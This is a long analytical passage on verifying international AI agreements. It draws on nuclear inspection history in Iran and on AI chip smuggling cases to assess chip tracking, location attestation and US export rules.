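A nuclear test inspection can still find evidence after four days of debate, because the host cannot move the underground cavity or make xenon decay faster. Chips can be moved, and at a relocation rate of 20 per cent a day, the chance that they are still at the site halves about every 3.5 days, faster than xenon-133 decays. That chance falls to 45 per cent by the end of the council's debate and to 30 per cent by the time inspectors land. An operator with trucks waiting could reduce the half-life to hours. An AI agreement would do better to adopt the chemical weapons treaty's voting rule and shorten that treaty's deadlines.

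### Access that reassures and exposes

Governments argued about inspections for nuclear tests long before this treaty. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were meant to help because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

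The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this conflict as the main reason why arms control is so rare. Two rivals could both save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but each needs proof that the other is complying. The access that provides this proof can also reveal weaknesses that would help the other side in a war. Suppose a_min is the least access that would convince the watching state, and a_max is the most the host can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

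a_min ≤ a_max

Coe and Vaynman find this obstacle in three arms races: Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. The obstacle can sometimes be overcome, as it was under New START, whose inspectors could count covered warheads because they needed only the number.

Mixed-use sites make agreement harder. Inspectors need to see more to tell forbidden work from permitted work, which raises a_min. The sites also hold other secrets, which lowers a_max. Daley cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI clusters between the two.

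Managed access is meant to raise a_max. Under the chemical weapons convention, the host may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present. It may ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. In return, it must try to settle the inspectors' concern by other means, and it may not use secrecy to hide a violation. After several years of trial inspections at British government sites, a Foreign Office official told Tucker's workshop that no building was too sensitive for some form of access.

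A government might suspect a forbidden training run in a declared data centre with twenty halls, some used by the army and some by banks. Inspectors can count the chips fairly easily by counting covered racks and opening a few chosen at random, without seeing a screen. If the count itself is sensitive, the host could instead prove just that the total is below an agreed limit.

Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. If the host logs off its computers, as the chemical rules allow, it hides the activity that inspectors came to check. A chemist can test a sample for a nerve agent without learning how the plant makes its fertiliser, but there is no equivalent sample for a training run. Measuring the power supply comes closest, but it cannot show whose model the chips are training or detect a run that finished before the inspectors arrived. According to *Verification methods for international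 AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), inspectors will probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect unauthorised training.

Random selection doesn't solve this problem either, because the operator can pause the forbidden run or move it to another hall over the internal network as soon as the inspectors announce their choice. If the run stayed where it was, inspectors who chose five of the twenty halls would have a 25 per cent chance of finding it if it used one hall, and a 72 per cent chance of picking at least one of its halls if it used four. The selection would have to apply to past records that the host can no longer change.

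Such records could themselves reveal secrets. Daley warns that a series of summary reports might disclose the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and that future AI systems may extract more from stored data than anyone can today. Daley proposes letting the host check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that doing so works for a whole inspection system facing a hostile state.

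An undeclared cluster may be easier to inspect than this declared one. If the agreement bans undeclared clusters outright, inspectors can count covered racks without needing to know what the army was computing.

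## Iranian sites cleared before inspectors arrived

Iran emptied, rebuilt or flattened three suspected nuclear sites before IAEA inspectors could take samples. The inspectors still found uranium at two of them.

| Site | Suspicion became public | Inspectors took samples | What Iran had removed | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric, a workshop | 20 February 2003 | 9–12 August 2003 | Centrifuges, other equipment, some walls | Particles of enriched uranium |
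| Lavizan-Shian, a military research centre | June 2004 | 28–30 June 2004 | Every building | Nothing nuclear |
| Turquzabad, a warehouse complex | 27 September 2018 | February 2019 | The contents of its containers | Particles of processed natural uranium |

### What happened at each site

Kalaye Electric was a site in Tehran owned by Iran's atomic energy organisation. After an exiled opposition group named the site, Iran told the IAEA it was a watch factory that also made a few parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, according to Iran Watch's *Kalaye Electric*. In March 2003, officials kept inspectors out of one building, saying it was a storeroom and they had no keys, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). They refused to let inspectors take samples that month and again in July, the IAEA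 reported in August.

Iran relented 170 days after the public accusation. By then, workers had taken out walls and repainted large parts of the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. The equipment had gone to another company in the city. In early October, Iranian officials told inspectors that all the centrifuges had been scrapped some time before, but at the end of the month they showed them the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site.

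The samples contained enriched uranium that did not match any material in Iran's declared inventory. The IAEA presented these results on 16 September, and on 21 October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop. Two other findings had also put pressure on Iran. The agency's centrifuge experts had already concluded that nobody could have built the machines at Natanz without such tests, and inspectors had found 1.9 kg of gas missing from two cylinders. Iran had blamed the loss on leaking valves, but now said it had used the gas in the tests.

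Inspectors got into Lavizan-Shian within weeks of asking, but Iran had already razed the whole site. Its buildings appear in satellite photographs from August 2003 and were gone by May 2004. Iran said that the city of Tehran had won the land back from the defence ministry, and supplied supporting documents. American officials accused Iran of also replacing the topsoil, according to Gulf News' *No sign of nuke work at suspect Iran site-diplomats*. Soil and plant samples showed no nuclear material, but according to the IAEA's 2004 report, the demolition made detection very difficult and left the agency unable to verify what Iran had done there.

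Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, named the Turquzabad warehouse in a speech at the UN in September 2018. But satellite images show that Iran had begun emptying the containers that summer, and it went on cleaning until the inspectors came, according to FDD (2019), a Washington think tank. Iran was probably alerted when Israeli agents stole a large part of its nuclear archive in January and Netanyahu showed it on television in April. In the decay model, disclosure therefore means the moment the operator first has reason to worry, which can be months before anyone makes the location public.

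### How inspectors find uranium in a cleaned building

Environmental sampling means wiping surfaces or collecting soil, plants or water, then testing the samples for traces of nuclear material.

1. An inspector opens a sealed kit that a laboratory packed in a clean room, puts on fresh gloves and wipes a surface with a small cotton cloth. Good places are those that cleaners miss, such as ventilation ducts, drains and the tops of door frames.
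2. The inspector seals the cloth in two bags and labels it with a code, so that the analysts don't know which country it came from.
3. The IAEA's laboratory near Vienna screens the cloth for radioactivity and sends samples on to partner laboratories in member states.
4. Analysts lift the dust off the cloth and pick out the few particles that contain uranium.
5. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, measures how much of each particle is uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent, and weapons usually use about 90 per cent.
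6. The agency compares the results with what the country has declared.

The analysis takes a while. The Kalaye results came back about five weeks after the inspectors' visit.

A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about five trillionths of a gram, but it contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, more than enough for a mass spectrometer to analyse. The uranium also decays very slowly, with a half-life of 4.5 billion years for uranium-238 and 700 million years for uranium-235. A cleaner can only carry particles away, and ordinary work with uranium gas or powder releases a great many of them.

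Suppose a workshop with 1,000 square metres of surfaces holds ten million particles, and cleaning removes 99.9 per cent of them. Ten thousand remain, or ten per square metre. If each wipe picks up everything on a tenth of a square metre, it collects one particle on average, and the chance that n wipes find at least one is

1 − e^(−n)

One wipe has a 63 per cent chance of picking up at least one particle, and ten wipes are almost certain to. If a second cleaning were as effective as the first, only ten particles would be left in the whole building, and ten wipes would have a 1 per cent chance of finding any. In practice, the second cleaning removes far less, because the particles that survived the first are lodged in cracks and ducts. Iran solved this problem at Lavizan-Shian by removing the surfaces.

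Traces can also survive a building's destruction. Israel bombed a suspected reactor at Deir al-Zor in Syria in 2007. Israel National News reported that inspectors later found many particles of processed uranium at one of three other locations allegedly linked to it. Syria allowed the sampling only in 2024, 17 years after the bombing, according to GPS Daily's *UN nuclear watchdog says finds uranium particles at Syria site*.

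The method's main weakness is that a sample is evidence only about the spot it came from, as FDD points out, so a clean wipe from one wall does little to show that the next room is clean.

### What the traces proved and what they left open

The particles found at Kalaye proved that undeclared uranium had been in the workshop or on its equipment, but not that Iran had enriched it. Some particles from the workshop and from imported parts contained up to about 70 per cent uranium-235. Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 per cent and blamed contaminated centrifuge parts from abroad. The IAEA took about 300 samples across Iran to test this claim. Imported parts carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, and Iranian-made parts carried mostly low-enriched uranium, which fitted Iran's account. But some of the highly enriched particles did not seem to come from the country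 that had supplied most of the parts. By November 2004, the agency thought the evidence on balance supported Iran's explanation for much of the contamination, but it had not ruled out secret enrichment.

The renovation made this question harder to answer, although it did not hide the uranium. Inspectors never saw the equipment in place and couldn't sample the rooms before it was removed. Particles of about 36 per cent uranium-235 did provide a useful match, because inspectors found them mainly in one room at Kalaye and also on balancing machines that Iran had moved from the workshop to another firm.

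*Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2019) describes the Turquzabad particles as natural uranium "of anthropogenic origin", meaning that somebody had processed it chemically. The uranium could have been processed elsewhere and arrived on contaminated equipment. Inspectors also couldn't tell from the particles how much material the warehouse had held or where the trucks took it, and they still don't know. In 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it had found further clues that sabotage had caused the contamination.

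Inspectors made more progress by combining evidence from several sites with documents. In 2020 they found processed uranium at two more undeclared sites, Varamin and Marivan (IAEA, 2025). They had found nothing in the soil at Lavizan-Shian, but in 2019 the agency obtained indications that Iran had drilled and processed an undeclared disc of uranium metal in 2003, and it pursued the matter as part of that site's case (IAEA, 2022). In May 2025 the agency assessed that the four sites and Iran's missing nuclear material were directly connected, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025).

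On 12 June 2025, more than six years after inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. Iran was obliged to explain the uranium particles in those samples, and the board based its finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The board could therefore make its finding without knowing where the uranium was.

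### Whether 24 days was too long

In July 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme. The deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*), set a deadline for resolving disputes over access to undeclared sites.

The IAEA first had to explain its concern and ask Iran for clarification, for which the deal set no time limit. If the answer didn't satisfy the agency, it could request access. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on access or another way to settle the matter. If they failed, a commission of the seven countries and the European Union had 7 days to decide, by at least five of its eight votes, what Iran must do. Iran then had 3 days to comply, so the process could take up to 24 days from the request for access.

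Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and a physicist who helped negotiate the deal, argued that 24 days was short enough because nobody could reliably remove every trace of uranium in that time. Kalaye is good evidence for this view, since Iran had seven times as long there and still left traces. An enrichment plant would be even harder to clear than a workshop, because it would have thousands of centrifuges and miles of contaminated pipe, and its road would be under satellite surveillance. The deadline was also better than having none. At Kumchang-ri, where no treaty obliged North Korea to open the site, access took 276 days.

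Critics replied that much of the work needed to build a bomb involves little or no uranium. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, warned that a long timetable worked least well for finding small undeclared activities, where inspectors most needed help. A team can test explosives, machine centrifuge parts or simulate a warhead on computers without releasing any uranium particles, and can clear a room of such equipment in days. Inspectors reached Lavizan-Shian soon after asking for access, but demolition had made sampling ineffective. The 24 days also began only with the access request, so the agency's earlier questions would already have warned Iran. If Iran still refused access after the 24 days, restoring UN sanctions could take another 65.

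Moniz was probably right about large amounts of uranium, and Heinonen was probably right about nearly everything else, including AI chips. At the decay model's rate of 20 per cent a day, the chance that the chips would still be at the site is 6 per cent after the first 14 days and less than 1 per cent after 24 days.

Enforcing the deadline also required five votes. The United States, the three European countries and the EU had exactly that many, enough to overrule Iran, Russia and China. After President Trump left the deal in 2018, the remaining four were one vote short. In 2020, Iran kept inspectors out of Varamin and Marivan for about seven months, and nobody used the procedure to end the refusal. The uranium particles were still there when the inspectors got in, but chips would have been removed by then.

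### Losing track of the uranium in June 2025

Sampling recovers evidence about places that inspectors weren't watching. At Iran's declared sites, inspectors had continuity of knowledge, which is better, but they lost it when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's finding. The IAEA stopped inspections at once and withdrew all its staff by the end of the month. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates how much enriched uranium Iran had on the day the attacks began.

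| Form and enrichment | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Gas, up to 2% uranium-235 | 2,391.1 |
| Gas, up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Gas, up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Gas, up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

The 60 per cent uranium matters most because it is already close to weapons grade. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kg of it is enough for one bomb if enriched further. Iran had 440.9 kg, enough for about ten bombs, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, or 98 per cent. A year later, the agency could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile.

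This uranium is also easy to move. The 60 per cent material weighs about 650 kg, including the fluorine that makes it a gas, and a few vehicles could carry it even in heavy containers. In February 2026, the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said in March that the agency believed a significant amount of the uranium was in those tunnels, but inspectors have not been able to check.

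When inspectors return, any container they cannot find could have been destroyed in the bombing, buried under rubble or driven away. Even if they accounted for 90 per cent of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, about one bomb's worth would still be missing. They would also have to search for centrifuges, which are a closer parallel to AI chips because both are machines that can be set up again elsewhere. Iran shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so the agency had lost count of centrifuges more than four years before the bombing.

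Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency reported on 13 November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether the plant held nuclear material.

Iran had let no inspectors into any of the bombed sites by then, although they had visited its Bushehr power reactor in June and September. Iran argued that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also worried that the agency's information would not stay confidential, and complained about a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its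 programme. The United States and Israel had bombed Iran again in February 2026, so its fear of attack had a real basis, though it would also be a convenient excuse for a government with something to hide. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

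### What an emptied data hall would leave behind

Chips leave no distinctive particles, since dust from a room full of them looks like dust from any other room with electronics. Inspectors would have to rely on other residual evidence, much of it in records held by third parties. How long that evidence lasts depends on national law and the firms involved, so the lifetimes below are rough.

| Evidence | How long it usually lasts | What it can show | What it leaves open |
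|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills and meter readings | Several years at the utility | How much power the site drew, and when | What the machines were doing |
| Cooling plant and heavy wiring | Years, unless someone strips the building | The largest load the site could support | Whether it ever ran at that load |
| Network cabling between racks | Days, if the operator pulls it out | That many machines worked closely together | What they computed |
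| Purchase and shipping records | Often five years or more | Who bought chips and where they went first | Where they are now |
| Network provider's traffic records | Weeks or months in detail | When large transfers left, and to what address | The contents, if encrypted |
| Staff testimony | Decades, with fading detail | What the site was for and who gave the orders | Whether the witness is right |

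Electricity records are the most useful starting point because the operator may not control them. The example cluster draws about 15 megawatts with cooling, so an 87-day training run would use about 31 gigawatt-hours, at a nearly constant rate day and night. Few warehouses have a reason to use power this way, and the date when consumption dropped sharply would suggest when the chips left. But monthly or even half-hourly readings are too infrequent to show the rapid rhythm that a live test of the power supply looks for. A state that shelters the site may also own the utility, and a site with its own generators would leave fuel bills instead.

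Cabling can help inspectors rule out cryptocurrency mining. Ten thousand H100s in a training cluster need at least ten thousand very fast links between them, while the same number of mining machines can share an ordinary internet connection. Rows of optical-fibre trays in an empty hall would therefore point towards AI or scientific computing. An operator who knows this will remove the cables but may leave the trays and the holes in the walls.

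Inspectors can combine such clues using Bayes' rule. Suppose they start with a 20 per cent suspicion that the hall held a large AI cluster. If the power record is five times as likely for such a cluster as for other uses, and the cable trays are ten times as likely, the probability rises to 93 per cent. This assumes that the two features don't tend to occur together in innocent halls, but they would in a legitimate supercomputing centre. The calculation also doesn't show whether the cluster did forbidden work, so it would be enough evidence of a violation only under a rule that bans undeclared clusters.

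A uranium particle at Kalaye was incriminating because it wasn't on the inventory Iran had submitted. Bills and cable trays likewise become much stronger evidence if the country has declared its large computing sites and the suspected site is not on the list.

The manufacturer, the shipper, the bank and perhaps the insurer all hold copies of purchase records, so an operator can't destroy them all. US rules require exporters to keep theirs for five years. Network records have the shortest useful life of any records held outside the site. If a 14-terabyte checkpoint left the building over the network on the night of the accusation, the provider's logs might show where it went, but only if inspectors ask before the provider deletes them. If an employee carried it out on a drive, the provider would have no log of it.

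Witnesses can answer questions that these records cannot. According to the IAEA, Iran had no detailed technical reports to show on its centrifuge tests at Kalaye, but the man who ran the research from 1992 to 2001 produced his personal notebooks. In 2003 and 2004, inspectors also interviewed a former official, who described buying the first centrifuge design in about 1987. Those interviews took place after Iran had promised full disclosure, and a witness whose government still denies everything may lie or refuse to talk. An AI inspectorate would therefore need the right to interview staff in private, preferably abroad and with their families. It would also need to know whom to interview, and the payroll records and access-card logs that identify staff can disappear as quickly as the servers.

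## AI chips and training data that have already been moved

In December 2025, the US technology news site The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Blackwell is Nvidia's chip generation after the H100, and US rules forbade its sale to China. According to the report, smugglers set up data centres, waited for them to pass a check and then took them apart, whereas Iran had cleared its suspected sites before inspectors arrived.

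### Data centres dismantled after a check

Six people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that servers went first to data centres in countries allowed to buy them, which The Decoder places in Southeast Asia. Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the equipment. Dealers then dismantled the servers, took the parts through customs under false pretences and reassembled them in China. DIGITIMES reported that some chips crossed borders in suitcases. The dealers reportedly preferred servers with eight chips because these are easier to transport and maintain. Four thousand Blackwells would fill 500 such servers and have nearly the computing power of the ten thousand H100s in the earlier example.

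The inspection was weak. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) describes the inspectors as companies that develop server equipment. They were checking goods that they or their partners had supplied, and they probably had no duty to return. An operator who already plans to relocate can start packing the equipment after passing the inspection.

Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom" data centres but followed up tips, and it called the reported smuggling "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware. The denial isn't worth much as evidence, since the alleged scheme was designed to fool Nvidia and the company had a commercial interest in believing its customers. But the accusation is also hard to check, because all six sources are anonymous and The Information didn't name the countries where the data centres were located. The other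 outlets repeated its story without confirming it. A senior US official had told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek tried to get H100s through Southeast Asian shell companies, according to a repost by the blog Awesome Capital (2025), but that official was also anonymous. The story is probably right in outline, mainly because US prosecutors have described similar methods in other cases.

### What prosecutors have alleged

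The figures in this table come from the US Justice Department.

| Case | What moved | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Four people in Florida | 400 A100 chips reached China; agents stopped 10 supercomputers containing H100s and another 50 H200s | Charges, November 2025 |
| Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly exported | Guilty pleas, made public in December 2025 |
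| Three people linked to the server maker Super Micro | At least $510 million of servers within a few weeks in spring 2025 | Charges, March 2026 |

The cases differ greatly in size. An A100 is an older chip with about a third of an H100's capacity, so the 400 in Florida amount to about 125 H100-equivalents. If an eight-chip server costs $400,000, $510 million buys 1,275 servers, almost exactly the number in the example cluster. Prosecutors say the $510 million of servers was part of $2.5 billion of sales to one company in Southeast Asia.

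Prosecutors in the Super Micro case also allege that the group set out thousands of realistic but nonworking dummy servers for auditors to count. A count doesn't show whether servers work. The auditors would have done better to switch on a random sample and make each chip do something that only a genuine chip can do.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments of advanced chips at high risk of diversion, as quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* says people in the supply chain knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. A tracker can show where the trucks went, which was unknown in Iraq and at Turquzabad. But investigators have to pick the right shipment before it leaves, and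 a smuggler who repacks the servers may find the device.

### When the data travels and the chips stay

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with 15 hard drives each. The drives held data for training an AI model, and the engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers planned to take the finished model's weights, a few hundred gigabytes, home with them. Malaysian officials looked into the matter, according to press reports listed in the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*.

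Carrying the drives made sense because there was so much data. Sending one petabyte (a thousand terabytes) over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes more than nine days, while a flight from Beijing takes a few hours. A network provider can also notice a long, heavy transfer more easily than a customs officer can notice drives in a suitcase.

US rules did not forbid renting chips abroad at the time, although the OECD's summary calls the data "smuggled". The US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The evidence for the trip is one newspaper's investigation, which others repeated. That investigation is more detailed than the account of the dismantled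 data centres, and what it describes is much easier to do.

The case is hard for an inspectorate because the chips were at their registered address before, during and after the training, so a count would have found none missing. Only the drives, the engineers and eventually the weights moved, and a tip about this run would have been out of date once the rental ended. A training job can also move between rented clusters far more often than anyone could truck servers around. Finding such a job depends on the data centre's customer records and on rules that make the operator keep them.

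### How many chips have no known place

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the diversion "indisputable" but describes its volume as unknown. Court cases can't provide a total because they include only smugglers who were caught, and there is no way to tell what share of the smuggling they represent.

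Epoch AI investigated who owns the existing AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the results, which cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

| Chips | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China, but not to a company | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, both small known companies and unknown ones | 3.36 | 17% |
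| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A cluster of ten thousand chips would be 0.3 per cent of the 3.36 million in the third row, so no one could tell from an estimate of this kind that it was missing.

Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish where they are. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that hold about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15 per cent. It covered only large facilities and used public sources, so a government with legal powers could surely do better. Most of the other chips are presumably in ordinary company data centres. But an outsider who knows that a company owns half a million chips still can't tell how many are in each building, or notice if ten thousand are moved out.

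Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the agreement restricts even quite small clusters, tracking new chips from the factory is still workable but searching for hidden clusters is not. If factory tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would have to search only once, for the chips that existed when the agreement began. That stock is currently 20.2 million chips.

### How a chip can prove roughly where it is

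Location attestation lets a chip report its position remotely. The chip holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages so that others can verify the signature but not forge it.

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which proves that the reply came from something holding that chip's key.
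4. The server measures how long the round trip took and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 200,000 km a second in ordinary optical fibre. A careful inspectorate would use its speed in empty space, 300,000 km a second, because a cheat might send the reply over a radio link or a special fibre, where signals travel nearly that fast.

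| Round trip | Greatest distance through fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |

Suppose an exporter has sold a server to a company in southern Malaysia and there is a landmark server in Singapore. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a signed reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is not in China, even under the stricter limit. In northern Vietnam, the same result would not rule out China, because Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border.

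An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is close, while a slow one may mean only that the network was busy or the cable route was indirect. Each extra millisecond the chip spends signing its reply adds 100 km to the distance estimate. The reply to a single landmark server only places the chip within a circle around that server, so using several servers in different directions narrows the area.

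Satellite positioning would be more precise, but GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and a cheat can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, accepted the lower precision because keeping chips out of a particular country doesn't require an exact address. It judged a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap.

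Finding a covert compute facility requires an address. Location attestation that only places a chip within a circle of 1,000 km radius leaves about 3 million square kilometres to search, and the result may not change at all if an operator trucks the servers 300 km to another warehouse in the same country. Attestation can detect when chips cross a distant border, but it offers little against relocation within a large country unless landmark servers stand within a few dozen kilometres of every site.

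*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats protection of the chip's private key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. A smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to sign replies with the copied key while the chip worked in China. Forwarding the server's request to the chip in China wouldn't work, because the round trip would take too long. A state has more time, money and laboratories for extracting keys than a smuggler does, so a system secure enough for export controls might not be secure enough for a treaty.

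A chip with no outside connection can't reply to a remote check. It might be broken, on its way to another country, or in a military data centre that its owner keeps offline for good reasons. Someone can be sent to check in person, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a US advocacy group, points to on-site audits as the alternative for offline data centres.

Older chips pose a similar problem. Some can probably run the software if their owners install it, and Nvidia announced an optional program of this kind in December 2025, but smugglers have no reason to opt in. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second, tamper-resistant processor beside an existing chip. This helps track declared chips but not those already hidden, because someone would have to find a chip before adding the processor.

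### US law in December 2026

No US law yet requires location checks on exported AI chips, but the Chip Security Act would, and it is close to passing. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The defence bill's text came out on 8 December and included all three. It was to go to the House rules committee the next day and then to both chambers for final votes (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days (cited in AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026).

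As drafted, the act would accept facility inspections, statements by the companies themselves or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These methods differ greatly in strength. For example, the owners of a dismantled data centre could falsely state that the chips were still there.

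*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, which mentions "periodic" on-site audits and gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that operators can clear a site before a predictable audit. The objection is sound, and it matters as much that an operator who knows the next audit is a year away can clear the site the day after this one. The requirement would also apply only to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it would miss chips that are already missing from the records and chips that never leave the United States.

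The rule on remote access, which BIS published on 19 November 2026, is already in force. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that Huang had resigned days earlier over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre business that buys from Nvidia.

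Under the new rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so about 750 H100s reach the threshold. If the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s, their combined performance was about three times the threshold.

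The threshold suits an export rule better than a training limit. At 40 per cent efficiency, 750 H100s take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a single run. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked and run as a unified whole, but a customer that rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies may stay below the threshold at each one.

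The rule also applies when a chip's use changes after export, which is its most useful feature for inspectors. A data centre in Malaysia that bought chips for local banks may need a licence before it hands them to a Chinese customer. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer's parent company is American. Each application will give BIS a record of who was supposed to hold the chips. BIS had already said that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia need a licence, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). The new rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027,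 so its details may change.

### A single visit compared with a continuing record

At the quiet relocation rate of 5 per cent a month used earlier, a one-time count of the chips at a site has a 55 per cent chance of still being correct after a year. The chance is lower if the operator set the site up only to pass the check.

A continuing record tracks each chip from the factory through every sale and move until it is destroyed, much as inspectors tracked numbered missiles under the missile treaties. If chips in a declared data centre must send a signed reply every week, investigators will learn of a theft or removal within seven days. The operator probably can't get the servers running again that soon unless a second building is ready, so investigators might be warned before training resumes. With one audit a year, the next audit comes an average of six months after a removal.

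Timed signals and physical inspections work best together. CSET compared several ways of checking a chip's location and preferred timed signals, with inspections to follow up suspicious results. It recommends having a certified third party run the servers and making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise, a reseller can truthfully report that it no longer has the chips, and no one is required to know who does. CSET expects the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention.

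One shortcoming would be the number of false alarms. If two million chips have to reply every week, and one in a thousand fails to reply for an innocent reason, such as a fault or a cut cable, inspectors would get 2,000 false alarms a week. They would easily notice if 4,000 chips at one address stopped replying on the same night. But an operator could move the same number over ten weeks by removing 40 a week from each of ten sites, and inspectors might mistake the extra 400 alarms a week for a rise in hardware faults.

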